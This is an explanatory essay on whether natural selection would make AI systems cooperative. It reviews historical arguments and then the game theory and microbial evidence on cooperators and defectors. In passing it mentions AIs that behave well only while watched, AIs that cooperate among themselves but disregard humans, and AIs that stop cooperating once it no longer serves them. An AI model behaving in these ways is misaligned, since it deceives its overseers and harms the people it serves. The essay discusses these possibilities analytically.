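# Cooperation as a subgoal of fitness: when natural selection favours cooperating groups and when defectors overrun them

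## The claim that selection makes agents friendly, and the terms it needs

Natural selection is the process by which some types in a population become more common because they leave more copies of themselves than other types do. It happens wherever the members of a population differ (variation), their offspring or copies resemble them (inheritance), and the differences affect how many they leave (differential fitness). It does not require genes or living bodies, since computer programs that copy themselves, or that people copy, can also meet these conditions.

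Cooperation is common in nature, from the cells of a body to human armies, but it is hard to explain by natural selection. A ground squirrel that calls out when a coyote or a weasel approaches helps its neighbours escape but puts itself in greater danger. A neighbour that never calls benefits from the warnings without taking that risk, so one would expect silent squirrels to take over. Biologists and game theorists have worked out many ways cooperation can survive despite this.

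Some writers on AI argue that selection will make AI systems friendly without anyone having to build friendliness in. They reason that if AI systems vary, copy themselves and compete, selection will act on them as it acted on animals, and that they will come to cooperate because a group that cooperates beats individuals who fight each other. On this view, cooperation is a subgoal of fitness, a means to leaving more copies.

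### From a mailing list in 2000 to a keynote in 2025

The Extropians, a group of technological optimists, discussed the claim on their mailing list as early as September 2000. A member writing as Zero Powers asked why an AI would want to be friendly to humans, whose problems would probably look puny to it. In *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) replied that Powers had described how an evolved human would feel, with inherited mechanisms for spotting cheats and avoiding exploitation. Another member suggested that an AI built by humans would itself be a product of evolution. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had shaped the builders, and that nobody could infer from this that the AI would behave like them. If he was right, human evolution can't support the claim that AIs will be friendly, and selection would have to act on the AIs themselves.

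J. R. Molloy (2000) proposed that the same evening. Once researchers have one AI, he wrote, they can copy it by the million and let the copies compete for the right to reproduce: "The friendliest AIs get to reproduce, the rest get terminated." After many generations of culling, the AIs would already be more trustworthy than any human by the time they surpassed human intelligence. This is selective breeding, like the breeding of dogs. People choose the winners, so an AI's fitness depends on whatever those people reward, and the plan does not require cooperating groups to outcompete others. It does require breeders who can tell a friendly AI from one that behaves well only while they watch. Eugene Leitl replied within hours, reminding Molloy that dogs bite and asking how he meant to supervise a billion AIs and guarantee that none would turn hostile in any possible situation.

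In the same message, Leitl (2000) gave the thread's most useful definition of friendliness, the "prevalence of cooperative strategies over defecting". A strategy is a rule for how to behave in an interaction, and to defect is to take what others provide and give nothing. Leitl expected friendliness to emerge among agents that meet repeatedly, recognise those they have dealt with before, and gain measurably from their interactions. An observer can measure friendliness in this sense by counting the cooperative and defecting strategies in a population, without knowing what any agent feels or wants. The definition covers only the agents that take part in the interactions, and Leitl doubted that humans would be among them.

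When the two men met again at the end of the month, Leitl argued that AIs would copy themselves faster than anyone could add hardware, so they would soon compete for scarce resources and the less fit would perish. Molloy concluded that they would therefore be very friendly towards each other, which baffled Leitl. Molloy (2000) explained that he had sexual reproduction in mind, and that AIs would compete for mates and befriend the mates they won. The argument is weak because software can copy itself without a partner, and only the day before, Molloy (2000) had thought it as likely as not that AIs would avoid sex. But he did treat it as a separate question whether the friendliness of AIs towards each other would extend "to you and me", and answered only that perhaps it would.

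When another member asked what anybody meant by "friendly", Molloy (2000) replied that everyone had their own idea. A message from Jeff Davis two days later shows the trouble this causes. Davis (2000) wrote that cooperation is the rule in nature and that competition is one form of it, because the lion that culls weak wildebeest keeps the herd strong. If predation counts as cooperation, hardly any outcome could count against the claim. Davis also wrote that awareness of the value of cooperation rises with intelligence. That claim is about what intelligent agents understand, so it could be true of an AI that had never been under selection.

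Stefan Pernar went further than the Extropians and took selection as the source of goodness itself. *Benevolence* argues that what we call good is simply what natural selection has preserved. An AI able to improve itself would have to attend to its own fitness, because otherwise a rival that did so would replace it. Pernar saw that an AI told to "do good" might read the instruction as "increase fitness" and turn all available matter into computing hardware. He therefore proposed writing human welfare into the AI's highest goal, beginning with the reduction of involuntary human suffering. He never argues that cooperating groups win, but his paper is still useful because it shows an admirer of selection declining to rely on it for human welfare.

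J. Storrs Hall, a researcher in nanotechnology and AI, supplied the missing mechanism. He separated two kinds of selection that Molloy had treated as one. Hall told an audience in about 2007 that selection favours machines that work better as long as engineers decide which designs to copy. Once AIs help to design their successors, he said, an AI with a motive to get its own ideas into the next generation has an edge, and selection pushes towards self-interest. Hall thought this need not be bad, citing as evidence computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod had run. Small programs played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cheating always scores higher in a single round, and the programs with higher scores had more descendants in the next generation. Over many generations, populations of cooperating programs emerged.

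Hall called the pattern in these results the moral ladder. The program that rises in a given population tends to be slightly nicer than average, because a few nice programs find each other and prosper together. Very nice programs from a later stage "get eaten alive" when put back among the cheats of an earlier one. He concluded that a designer should teach an AI about the ladder so that it would seek out groups of nice agents and join them. At the end of his talk *Ethics for Machines*, Hall predicted that AIs which began with the right traits, including self-interest and the ability to prove themselves trustworthy, would probably keep them as they evolved. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, he stated the general principle that where autonomous agents can recognise each other, cooperators can prosper and eventually become evolutionarily stable. He also warned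 that some AIs might be so much more capable than others that the pressure to reciprocate would vanish.

Mark Waser made the claim most boldly. His paper *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008) proposed such a system as a route to safe AI. According to *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012), he holds that Friendly AI is "essentially inevitable" because greater intelligence goes with greater cooperation. Yudkowsky introduced the term "Friendly AI" for advanced AI that aims to benefit humans.

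In comments on the forum LessWrong, collected as *SIAI, Yudkowsky, Friendly AI, CEV, and Morality*, Waser argued that having goals is good for survival, that cooperating is good for goals, and that morality appears to be about promoting cooperation. Waser concluded that human morality is evolving towards something objective, namely whatever is good for cooperation. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is ambiguous about whose goals benefit. My cooperating with you is certainly good for your goals, but the argument requires it to be good for mine.

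The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave the latest version of this claim in a keynote in San Diego in December 2025. He was answering a familiar fear, taken from the essayist Scott Alexander, that when vast numbers of AIs compete for limited resources, competition will strip out every value that does not help them reproduce. Earlier that year the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had examined a similar worry in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, which looked for ways in which good values might be at an inherent disadvantage. Millidge replied, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, that the same ruthless competition had already produced creatures with values, including humans. "Competition naturally creates cooperation", he said, because when people are fighting each other and some form a group, the group becomes far more powerful than any individual.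 On his account, affection exists because friends help each other to survive, and anger exists because it punishes cheats.

Millidge thought that even an agent that cares only about its own reproduction would do well to cooperate, but he did not think cooperation would evolve automatically. He called defection a constant problem and listed conditions under which cooperative values evolve. The title he used when he reposted the talk on his own site, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Millidge, 2026), also implies that the outcome depends on conditions.

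### Three claims in one

The argument that runs from Leitl to Millidge contains three claims, and any of them can be false while the others are true.

1. Groups whose members cooperate outcompete groups, or collections of individuals, whose members do not.
2. Selection therefore produces cooperation and keeps it.
3. The cooperation extends to humans.

The first claim is about contests, and it can fail where there is nothing to gain by joining forces or where one individual is stronger than any group that could form against it. The second claim is about what happens to a population over many generations. Despite the word "therefore", it does not follow from the first claim alone. An army may defeat every rival while the soldiers who avoid the fighting survive best, in which case its victory does not make its next generation braver. The second claim also has two parts, that cooperation can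 get started and that it can persist once it is common, and either could be true without the other.

The third claim concerns who belongs to the cooperating group. AIs might cooperate perfectly with each other and still show humans as little regard as humans show the animals on a building site. Leitl's definition covers cooperation among AIs, whereas Friendliness means that an AI system benefits humans and keeps doing so. The third claim does not depend on the first two in every version of the argument. If Molloy's breeders could do what he asked of them, they would produce AIs that were friendly to humans without any contest between groups.

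### Fitness, and what a "subgoal" of it could be

The fitness of a type is the expected number of copies or offspring it leaves, relative to other types in the population. "Expected" sets luck aside: a well-adapted animal that lightning strikes was no less fit. "Relative" matters more. Suppose that a share *p* of a population cooperates, that each cooperator leaves on average *w*<sub>C</sub> copies, and that each of the others leaves *w*<sub>D</sub>. The cooperators' share in the next generation is then

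*p*′ = *p* *w*<sub>C</sub> / (*p* *w*<sub>C</sub> + (1 − *p*) *w*<sub>D</sub>).

A type can grow in number while its share of the population shrinks towards zero. Suppose half the population cooperates and leaves two copies each, while the other half leaves three. Both types multiply, but the cooperators fall from 50% to 40% of the population in one generation.

Hall observed that an AI can leave more copies of itself by being useful enough that people buy more of them. A commercial model that customers like, and that its developer therefore builds on, has high fitness in this sense, even though reproduction is not one of its goals.

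In the design that *Creating Friendly AI* describes, a system wants a supergoal as an end in itself, and wants a subgoal only because it predicts that the subgoal will lead to the supergoal. Selection doesn't predict or want anything, so cooperation can't literally be a "subgoal of fitness". Writers often speak as if selection had goals; Anthony Berglas, for example, calls the propagation of our genes our "underlying super goal". The phrase could sensibly have either a historical or a psychological meaning. In the historical sense, agents cooperate today because cooperating helped their ancestors to leave copies, whatever the agents themselves now want. Pernar's example of food works this way. People enjoy eating because ancestors who did not enjoy it failed to survive lean winters, and few people think about descendants while they eat. In the psychological sense, an agent has its own reproduction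 as a goal and cooperates because it works out that cooperating would serve that goal. Yudkowsky's objection to the hopeful argument depends on this difference, because the second kind of agent has a reason to stop cooperating once cooperation no longer serves its reproduction.

### The games

A cooperator is an agent that incurs a cost *c* to give a benefit *b* to one or more others. A defector takes the benefits that others provide and incurs no cost. Both *b* and *c* are changes in fitness, and *b* is larger than *c*. *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, an essay on AI alignment, uses "cooperation" more loosely, as everyday speech does, for any mutually beneficial action within the group, such as trade. But when both parties gain immediately and neither can cheat, self-interest explains the behaviour, so cooperation is puzzling only when it has a cost to the cooperator.

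The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game in which individual and shared interests conflict. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The table gives the payoff to the player whose choice is on the left, first in general and then for *b* = 3 and *c* = 1.

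| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | *b* − *c* = 2 | −*c* = −1 |
| Defect | *b* = 3 | 0 |

An agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other agent does. Against a cooperator, it gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Against a defector, it gets 0 by defecting and loses 1 by cooperating. But two cooperators get 2 each, while two defectors get nothing.

The public goods game models cooperation in groups larger than two. Each of *n* members may contribute *c* to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by *m* and shared equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. The game is a dilemma when *m* lies between 1 and *n*, because the group gains from every contribution but the contributor gets back less than it put in. In a group of five with *c* = 1 and *m* = 3, each member ends 2 ahead if everyone contributes. If one member holds back, the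 pool comes to 12 and each share is 2.4, so that member ends 2.4 ahead and the other four end 1.4 ahead. Millidge's group of allies faces much the same dilemma if the members share the spoils equally and fighting harms whoever does it.

To get from a single game to a population one needs two more terms. A type invades when it increases from rarity in a population that consists of another type. A strategy is evolutionarily stable when no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone plays it. For players who meet in random pairs there is an exact test. Write E(S, T) for the payoff to a player of strategy S who meets a player of strategy T. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, either

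E(S, S) > E(T, S),

or the two are equal and E(S, T) > E(T, T). The first comparison usually decides the matter, because while T is rare almost every opponent is an S. Only when T does exactly as well as S against those opponents do the occasional meetings with another T make a difference.

A strategy can be stable in this sense and still leave everyone who plays it badly off. Stability also differs from the ability to invade. For example, the nicest of Hall's programs did well among their own kind but died out among cheats. The second of the three claims therefore depends on whether a few cooperators can invade a population of defectors, and whether a population of cooperators can keep a few defectors out.

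## How defectors spread inside a cooperating group

In the five-member public goods game, a contributor gives up 1, adds 3 to the pool and gets back a fifth of that, 0.6, so it ends up 0.4 worse off than if it had not contributed. Each of the other four members gains 0.6 without giving up anything for it. The table shows the payoffs for every possible number of contributors.

| Contributors | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each defector | Total for the group |
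|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | – | 10 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

A member who stops contributing gains 0.4 however many others still contribute. The first to stop goes from 2 to 2.4, the second from 1.4 to 1.8, and so on down the table. Each time, the group's total falls by 2. Once all five have stopped, each has 0 instead of 2, although each raised its own payoff by stopping.

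Defectors can spread even when their group succeeds. Suppose that every member leaves one offspring plus its payoff. In a group with one defector, the four cooperators leave 2.4 offspring each and the defector leaves 3.4. The group grows from 5 members to 13, while a group of five defectors only replaces itself. Yet the share of cooperators in the growing group falls from 80% to 74%. If the group also conquers a neighbour and divides the spoils equally, so that each member leaves 5 more offspring, cooperators leave 7.4 each and the defector 8.4, and the cooperators' share falls to 78%. The conquest slows their decline but doesn't reverse it, because the defector gets the same share of the spoils as everyone else. Millidge may well be right that a group is far more powerful than any individual, but that power helps cooperators relative to defectors only if cooperators get more of the benefits,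 or if cooperative groups replace other groups fast enough to make up for the losses inside each.

### From one group to a whole population

Suppose now that a large population repeatedly forms groups of five at random, plays the game once and breaks up again. The standard tool for following such a population is the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average. Write *x* for the share of cooperators, *f*<sub>C</sub> and *f*<sub>D</sub> for the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, and *F* for the average payoff of everyone. Then

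d*x*/d*t* = *x* (*f*<sub>C</sub> − *F*), where *F* = *x* *f*<sub>C</sub> + (1 − *x*) *f*<sub>D</sub>.

Putting the second expression into the first gives

d*x*/d*t* = *x* (1 − *x*) (*f*<sub>C</sub> − *f*<sub>D</sub>).

As long as both types are present, the direction of change depends only on which of them earns more. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) affects the speed and is small when either type is rare, so the share of defectors changes slowly at first when there are only a few in a large population of cooperators. The equation also works when strategies spread without reproduction. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012), for instance, applies it to players who tend to imitate whoever is more successful.

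When groups form at random, cooperators and defectors can expect the same number of contributors among their four partners, namely 4*x*. Each of these is worth 0.6 to them, so both types get 2.4*x* from their partners. A cooperator also pays 1 and gets 0.6 of it back. Hence *f*<sub>D</sub> = 2.4*x* and *f*<sub>C</sub> = 2.4*x* − 0.4, and

d*x*/d*t* = −0.4 *x* (1 − *x*).

This is always negative while both types exist, so defectors take over. For a general multiplier *m* and group size *n*, the difference in payoff is *mc*/*n* − *c*. *Coevolutionary dynamics of population and institutional rewards in public goods games* (2023) derives the same expression, apart from a term for rewards. Within a mixed group, a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator, the full cost of contributing. Across the population, the difference is only 0.4 because a cooperator's group always includes its own contribution.

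If payoffs measure growth per generation, the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls by about a third in each generation. A population that starts with 99% cooperators falls to 50% after about eleven and a half generations and to 1% after about 23. The average payoff is 2*x*, so it falls from 1.98 to 1 and then to 0.02 over the same period. Selection keeps replacing cooperators with defectors because defectors earn more, even though this lowers the average payoff.

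The prisoner's dilemma gives an even simpler result. If players meet in random pairs, cooperators' average payoff is *c* lower than defectors', however large the benefit *b* is, because both receive *b* equally often. *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020) solved the equation numerically for a population that began with nineteen cooperators for every defector, and the cooperators still died out. A few cooperators could not return afterwards either, because they would lose *c* and hardly ever meet each other. So under random mixing, cooperation can neither start nor persist unless the payoffs differ from those of a dilemma.

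### Games in which cooperation needs no further support

Cooperators take over under random mixing if the multiplier in the public goods game is larger than the number of group members, because each contribution then returns more than the contributor gave. With a multiplier of 6 and five members, a contribution of 1 returns 1.2 to the contributor. A defector still does better than the others in its group. If the other four contribute, it ends with 4.8 and they end with 3.8 each, although it would have had 5 if it had contributed too. Contributors win when there are many groups and everyone competes with the whole population. If the five were the whole population, the defector's share would grow, because fitness is relative.

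Something an animal does for its own benefit may also help others. The cost *c* is then zero or negative, and the help is a by-product. Sentinel duty in meerkats, small mongooses that live in groups, may be an example, although it looks like a sacrifice, much like a ground squirrel's warning call. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, point out that a meerkat that shirks may gain nothing if watching directly benefits the watcher. Some animals that appear to have resolved a conflict may therefore never have had one.

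Cooperation is harder to establish in the stag hunt, because it benefits a hunter only if the partner cooperates too. Two hunters can each catch a hare alone, worth 1, or catch a stag together, worth 3 to each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If a share *x* of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter can expect 3*x* and a hare hunter gets 1, so stag hunters do better only when *x* is above one third. The whole population ends up hunting stag if *x* starts above this threshold and hare if it starts below. Both outcomes are evolutionarily stable, so cooperation persists once it is common enough, but a few cooperators cannot spread among hare hunters.

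The snowdrift game has the opposite pattern. A snowdrift blocks the road for two drivers. A clear road is worth 3 to each, and shovelling takes 1 off the payoff of a driver who does it alone, or 0.5 off each if both shovel. Two shovellers therefore get 2.5 each. If only one shovels, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 3, and if neither does, both get 0. Each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. If a fraction *x* of the population shovels, shovellers earn 2 + 0.5*x* on average and the others earn 3*x*, so the two do equally well when 80% shovel. This mixture is stable because shovellers earn less than the others when their share rises above 80% and more when it falls below. Its average payoff is 2.4, compared with the 2.5 that everyone would get if everyone shovelled.

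| Game, under random mixing | Can a few cooperators invade defectors? | Can a few defectors invade cooperators? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, or public goods game with the multiplier below group size | No | Yes | All defect |
| Public goods game with the multiplier above group size, or a by-product | Yes | No | All cooperate |
| Stag hunt | No | No | All cooperate or all defect, depending on the start |
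| Snowdrift game | Yes | Yes | A stable mixture |

### Telling which game a real interaction is

Researchers can rarely measure all the payoffs in a real population, but they can put a few cooperators among defectors, and a few defectors among cooperators, and see which type increases. A single contest at equal numbers would not be enough, because in the examples above cooperators increase from 50% in both the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, but take over completely only in the stag hunt.

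Experimenters also need to grow each type alone, because a strain that wins in a mixture may simply grow faster without exploiting the other. *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats* (2012) reports this test in *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that secretes a substance to collect scarce iron. A non-producing mutant grew better among producers than on its own, both at equal numbers and when it made up one cell in ten thousand. Producers grew worse in the equal mixture than on their own. The experimenters stopped after 48 hours, about six generations, so that unrelated mutations would not have time to spread and affect the result.

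Sometimes the advantage of defectors shrinks as they become more common. *Inactivation of MexT in Pseudomonas aeruginosa PAO1 destabilizes cooperation* (2026) describes this pattern in a related bacterium. A snowdrift game requires a shrinking advantage, but the shrinking alone does not prove that there is one, because cooperators and defectors coexist stably only if defectors do worse than cooperators once they are common enough.

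Yeast cells that feed on sucrose secrete an enzyme that breaks it into simpler sugars. The producer keeps about 1% of these sugars, and the rest drift away to other cells. In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) mixed producers with defectors, a strain that lacked the gene for the enzyme. They started 60 cultures at different densities and with different shares of producers, and diluted each culture every day for five days. The cultures that began above a certain threshold moved towards a mixture with about 8.6% producers. Producers have the advantage when they are rare, because the little sugar they keep is more than the almost none that defectors get. Once producers are common, every cell has plenty of sugar, and defectors do better because they don't use resources to make the enzyme.

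### Defectors in *Myxococcus xanthus*

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that hunts other bacteria in swarms. When it starves, tens of thousands of cells gather into a structure called a fruiting body, where a small minority turn into spores that can survive until food returns. *Group Maintenance in Aggregative Multicellularity* (Jahan, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 90% of the cells die in the process. A strain would have a large advantage if more of its own cells became spores while other strains' cells died.

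Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, tested what such strains do to a population over several rounds. According to *MyxoEE-2*, the laboratory's own description of the experiment, the researchers used three genetically distinct defector strains, which microbiologists call cheaters. These strains are bad at making the signal molecules that cells need to form fruiting bodies, so they produce few spores or none when they starve alone. Among cooperators, they use the others' signals and produce more than their share of the spores. Each mixture started with 1% defectors and 99% cooperators and went through five cycles of growth in a rich broth followed by five days of starvation on agar plates.

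Defectors like these can also arise from the cooperators themselves. *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs* (Chen, Velicer and Yu, 2017) describes a defector that descends from the cooperative strain and differs from it by 14 mutations. The mutations built up while its ancestors lived in nutrient-rich liquid in the laboratory, where they did not need to form spores.

Defectors can have a very large advantage over cooperators. In *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development* (2022), a defector strain that made up 1% of the cells before starvation made up about 25% of the living spores afterwards, so in a single round, a defector cell left about 33 times as many spores as a cooperator cell.

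The mixtures in Fiegna and Velicer's experiment had different outcomes over its five cycles. Some defectors and cooperators coexisted for a long time because which of them did better depended on how common each was. In other mixtures, the defectors spread until the population crashed. After a crash, sometimes the defectors died out while cooperators survived, and sometimes the whole population went extinct. In one defector strain, a single mutation after a crash restored cooperation, producing a strain the researchers named Phoenix. Phoenix displaced the original cooperator, and its defecting parent could not exploit it.

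The experiment confirms that defectors can invade from 1% and can destroy the population they live in. It also shows that these bacteria do not always follow the simple public goods game, which predicts that cooperators always disappear. The same pair of strains may even play different games at different times. Schaal, Manhes and Velicer found in *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024) that the amount of food the strains had before they starved could determine whether the defectors gained anything. The cultures were well mixed, so cells met nearly at random, as the replicator equation assumes. Cells in wild fruiting bodies are mostly close relatives, which makes it harder for defectors to spread.

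### Evolutionary suicide

The extinctions in *Myxococcus* are a case of evolutionary suicide. *Evolutionary suicide* (Parvinen 2005) defines it as adaptation that leaves a once viable population unable to survive. This can happen because selection acts on differences between types, so a type can spread by doing better than its rivals even if it makes the whole population worse off.

The five-member game can illustrate this if we add a death rate of 1 per generation for every individual. The replicator equation does not change, because the deaths affect both types equally, so defectors spread exactly as before. But the growth rate of the whole population is now 2*x* − 1. A population that starts with 99% cooperators grows quickly at first, then begins to shrink after about eleven and a half generations, when cooperators fall below half. Once nearly everyone defects, it loses about 63% of its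 members each generation and soon dies out. A defector would not do better by cooperating at any point, even in the last generation.

Rankin and colleagues distinguish a "collapsing" tragedy, in which selfish behaviour destroys the shared resource, from a "component" tragedy, in which it lowers the group's average fitness but the group survives. In the Cape honey bee, workers may stop helping and reproduce for themselves until the colony collapses. In *Melipona* bees, more of the young become queens than would be best for the colony, but enough become workers to keep it going. Rankin and colleagues expect component tragedies to be very common. Collapsing tragedies are harder to count because little remains to observe once the resource has vanished.

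Most of the evidence for evolutionary suicide comes from models. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores* (2019) notes that it occurs in many models but that empirical researchers have given it little attention, and cites Fiegna and Velicer as an exception. How easily it occurs can depend on what a model allows to evolve. In some models of public goods games, changes in population size let cooperators and defectors coexist. *Adaptive dynamics of cooperation may prevent the coexistence of defectors and cooperators* (Parvinen, 2010) found that if individuals can instead evolve any level of contribution, this coexistence may disappear and the population may even go extinct. Defectors are not the only possible cause, since Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013) showed that a population can drive itself extinct even when the fitness of a type does not depend on how common the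 other types are.

Selection can also leave a population alive but fragile. In Sanchez and Gore's yeast, the stable mixture with 8.6% cooperators was less than 10% smaller than a population of cooperators alone. The researchers diluted six populations of each kind about 32,000-fold for one day, instead of the usual 667-fold. All six populations of cooperators recovered, but all six mixed populations died out because the few cooperators left in them could not make enough sugar for the population to grow back.

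The speed of change also affected survival. When the researchers raised the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold in one step, only one of six mixed populations survived, but all six survived when the same increase came in two steps. Cooperators do better than defectors when sugar is scarce, so selection could raise their share while the population still had time to recover. The share of cooperators also rose in cultures that had already become too sparse, but those cultures still died out.

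## When selection between groups outweighs selection within them

Defectors do better than cooperators inside every mixed group, but a group with many cooperators may grow faster than a group with few. If the difference in growth is large enough, cooperators become more common in the whole population even while their share falls in each group.

Suppose one group of 100 has 80 cooperators and another group of 100 has 20. Each cooperator gives up 1 unit of fitness (*c* = 1) and adds 0.05 to the fitness of every member of its group, including itself, for a total benefit of *b* = 5. A defector leaves 10 offspring plus 5 times the fraction of cooperators in its group, and a cooperator leaves one fewer than a defector in the same group. Offspring are always the same type as their parent.

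| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 13 | 10 | 12.4 |
| Offspring per defector | 14 | 11 | 11.6 |
| Cooperators after | 1,040 of 1,320 (78.8%) | 200 of 1,080 (18.5%) | 1,240 of 2,400 (51.7%) |

Cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises in the population as a whole, because most of them live in the group where everyone reproduces more. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

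### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that divides such a change into separate parts. He extended it in 1972 to groups within a population, and W. D. Hamilton applied that version to altruism in 1975. *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System* (Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler, 2009) uses a form of the equation for groups that start at equal sizes. This form takes only a few lines to derive.

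Write *p*<sub>g</sub> for the share of cooperators in group *g*, *W*<sub>g</sub> for the average number of offspring its members leave, and *p*<sub>g</sub>′ for the share of cooperators among those offspring. E( ) stands for the average over all groups, so the overall share is *p* = E(*p*<sub>g</sub>) and the overall average fitness is *W* = E(*W*<sub>g</sub>). Each group contributes to the next generation in proportion to *W*<sub>g</sub>, which gives a new overall share of

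*p*′ = E(*W*<sub>g</sub> *p*<sub>g</sub>′) / *W*.

Now multiply both sides by *W*, subtract *Wp*, and write *p*<sub>g</sub>′ as *p*<sub>g</sub> + Δ*p*<sub>g</sub>, where Δ means the change over one generation:

*W* Δ*p* = [E(*W*<sub>g</sub> *p*<sub>g</sub>) − *Wp*] + E(*W*<sub>g</sub> Δ*p*<sub>g</sub>).

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of *W*<sub>g</sub> and *p*<sub>g</sub>, which is positive when groups with more cooperators grow faster. Hence

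*W* Δ*p* = Cov(*W*<sub>g</sub>, *p*<sub>g</sub>) + E(*W*<sub>g</sub> Δ*p*<sub>g</sub>).

The covariance is the effect of between-group selection, and the other term is the effect of within-group selection. The same steps work for individuals within a group. If each cooperator is scored 1 and each defector 0, *W*<sub>g</sub> Δ*p*<sub>g</sub> is the covariance, within group *g*, between an individual's score and its number of offspring. When cooperators leave *c* fewer offspring than defectors in the same group, this covariance is −*c* *p*<sub>g</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>g</sub>).

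In the example, the first group's average fitness is 13.2, which is 1.2 above the overall average of 12, and the second's is 10.8, which is 1.2 below it. Their shares of cooperators are likewise 0.3 above and 0.3 below the overall share of 0.5, so the covariance is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. Within-group selection contributes −0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16 in each group. Adding this to the covariance gives 0.20, and dividing by the average fitness of 12 gives 0.0167, the rise in the cooperators' share from 50% to 51.7%.

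A general condition follows. A group's average fitness is a constant plus (*b* − *c*) *p*<sub>g</sub>, so the covariance equals (*b* − *c*) *V*<sub>B</sub>, where *V*<sub>B</sub> is the variance of *p*<sub>g</sub> between groups. The average of *p*<sub>g</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>g</sub>) is the variance within groups, *V*<sub>W</sub>, and the two add up to the total variance *V*. This gives

*W* Δ*p* = (*b* − *c*) *V*<sub>B</sub> − *c* *V*<sub>W</sub> = *b* *V*<sub>B</sub> − *c* *V*,

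and cooperators increase when

*b* × (*V*<sub>B</sub> / *V*) > *c*.

Here *V*<sub>B</sub> is 0.09 and *V* is 0.25, so 36% of the variance lies between the groups. (The covariance is also 0.36, but only by coincidence.) Multiplying the benefit of 5 by 0.36 gives 1.8, which is more than the cost of 1, so cooperators gain. With a benefit of 2.5, the product would be 0.9 and cooperators would lose, although the more cooperative group would still grow faster.

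The between-group share of the variance ranges from zero, when every group has the same mixture and no benefit is large enough for cooperators to gain, to 1, when each group consists of a single type and cooperators gain whenever *b* exceeds *c*. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, argues that Hamilton's measure of relatedness is this share, and that kinship is only one of several processes that can raise it.

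### Why the gain does not last

If the two groups stay closed and keep growing without limit, the overall share of cooperators rises for eight generations, to 59%, as the first group outgrows the second. Over the same period, the share inside the first group drops from 80% to 69%. Once almost everyone belongs to that group, hardly any variance between groups remains, and the overall share falls along with the share inside the group. The overall share is back at 50% after 17 generations and continues towards zero.

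Cooperators also lose ground if the offspring of the first generation mix and form new groups of 100 at random. Chance still makes some groups more cooperative than others, but the between-group share of the variance in random groups of *n* is only 1/*n*. With *b* = 5 and *n* = 100, *b* times this share is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, far below the cost. Cooperators fall from 51.7% to 49.7% in the next generation, which more than cancels their earlier gain. With the same *b*, they would increase only if random groups had fewer than five members. This matches the earlier result for the public goods game, where cooperators under random mixing take over only if the multiplier is larger than the group.

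For cooperators to keep gaining, some process has to renew the differences between groups about as fast as within-group selection and mixing remove them.

### The dispute over group selection

Biologists have mostly disagreed about whether such processes are common in nature. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals breed less than they could so that their group does not exhaust its food. He argued that groups with restrained breeders survive while unrestrained groups starve. Teaching slides from the University of Utah illustrate the puzzle he was addressing with an experiment from 1887. A flicker, a North American woodpecker, normally lays eight to ten eggs, but one laid 71 in 72 days when an experimenter kept removing them.

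A restrained breeder is a cooperator in the sense used here, since it has fewer offspring than it could and leaves food for others. But the young of unrestrained neighbours eat that food too, so Wynne-Edwards's theory works only if restrained breeders live mostly among each other or unrestrained groups die out very often.

George Williams replied in 1966 that biologists should explain a trait by the simplest kind of selection that could account for it, and turn to a more complicated kind only when the evidence clearly requires it. A bird that lays fewer eggs, for example, may raise more surviving chicks, in which case its restraint does not reduce its fitness and group selection is not needed to explain it. Goodnight points out that this rule picks the most plausible explanation, which may not be how the trait evolved, and excludes group selection whenever a lower-level explanation is available.

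Williams's side won completely, and the psychologist Tooby (2023), in *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, calls the rejection of such ideas the most important advance in evolutionary biology since Darwin. His criticism extends beyond birds to explanations of human behaviour, such as the anthropologist Marvin Harris's account of warfare and male supremacy as forms of population control favoured by selection between cultures.

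John Maynard Smith had already modelled the objection in 1964. He imagined mice that live in haystacks. A mated female founds each colony, her descendants breed there for several generations, and then all the mice leave, mix and found new colonies. He assumed that defectors completely take over any haystack that starts with some, but that more mice leave a haystack of cooperators than one of defectors.

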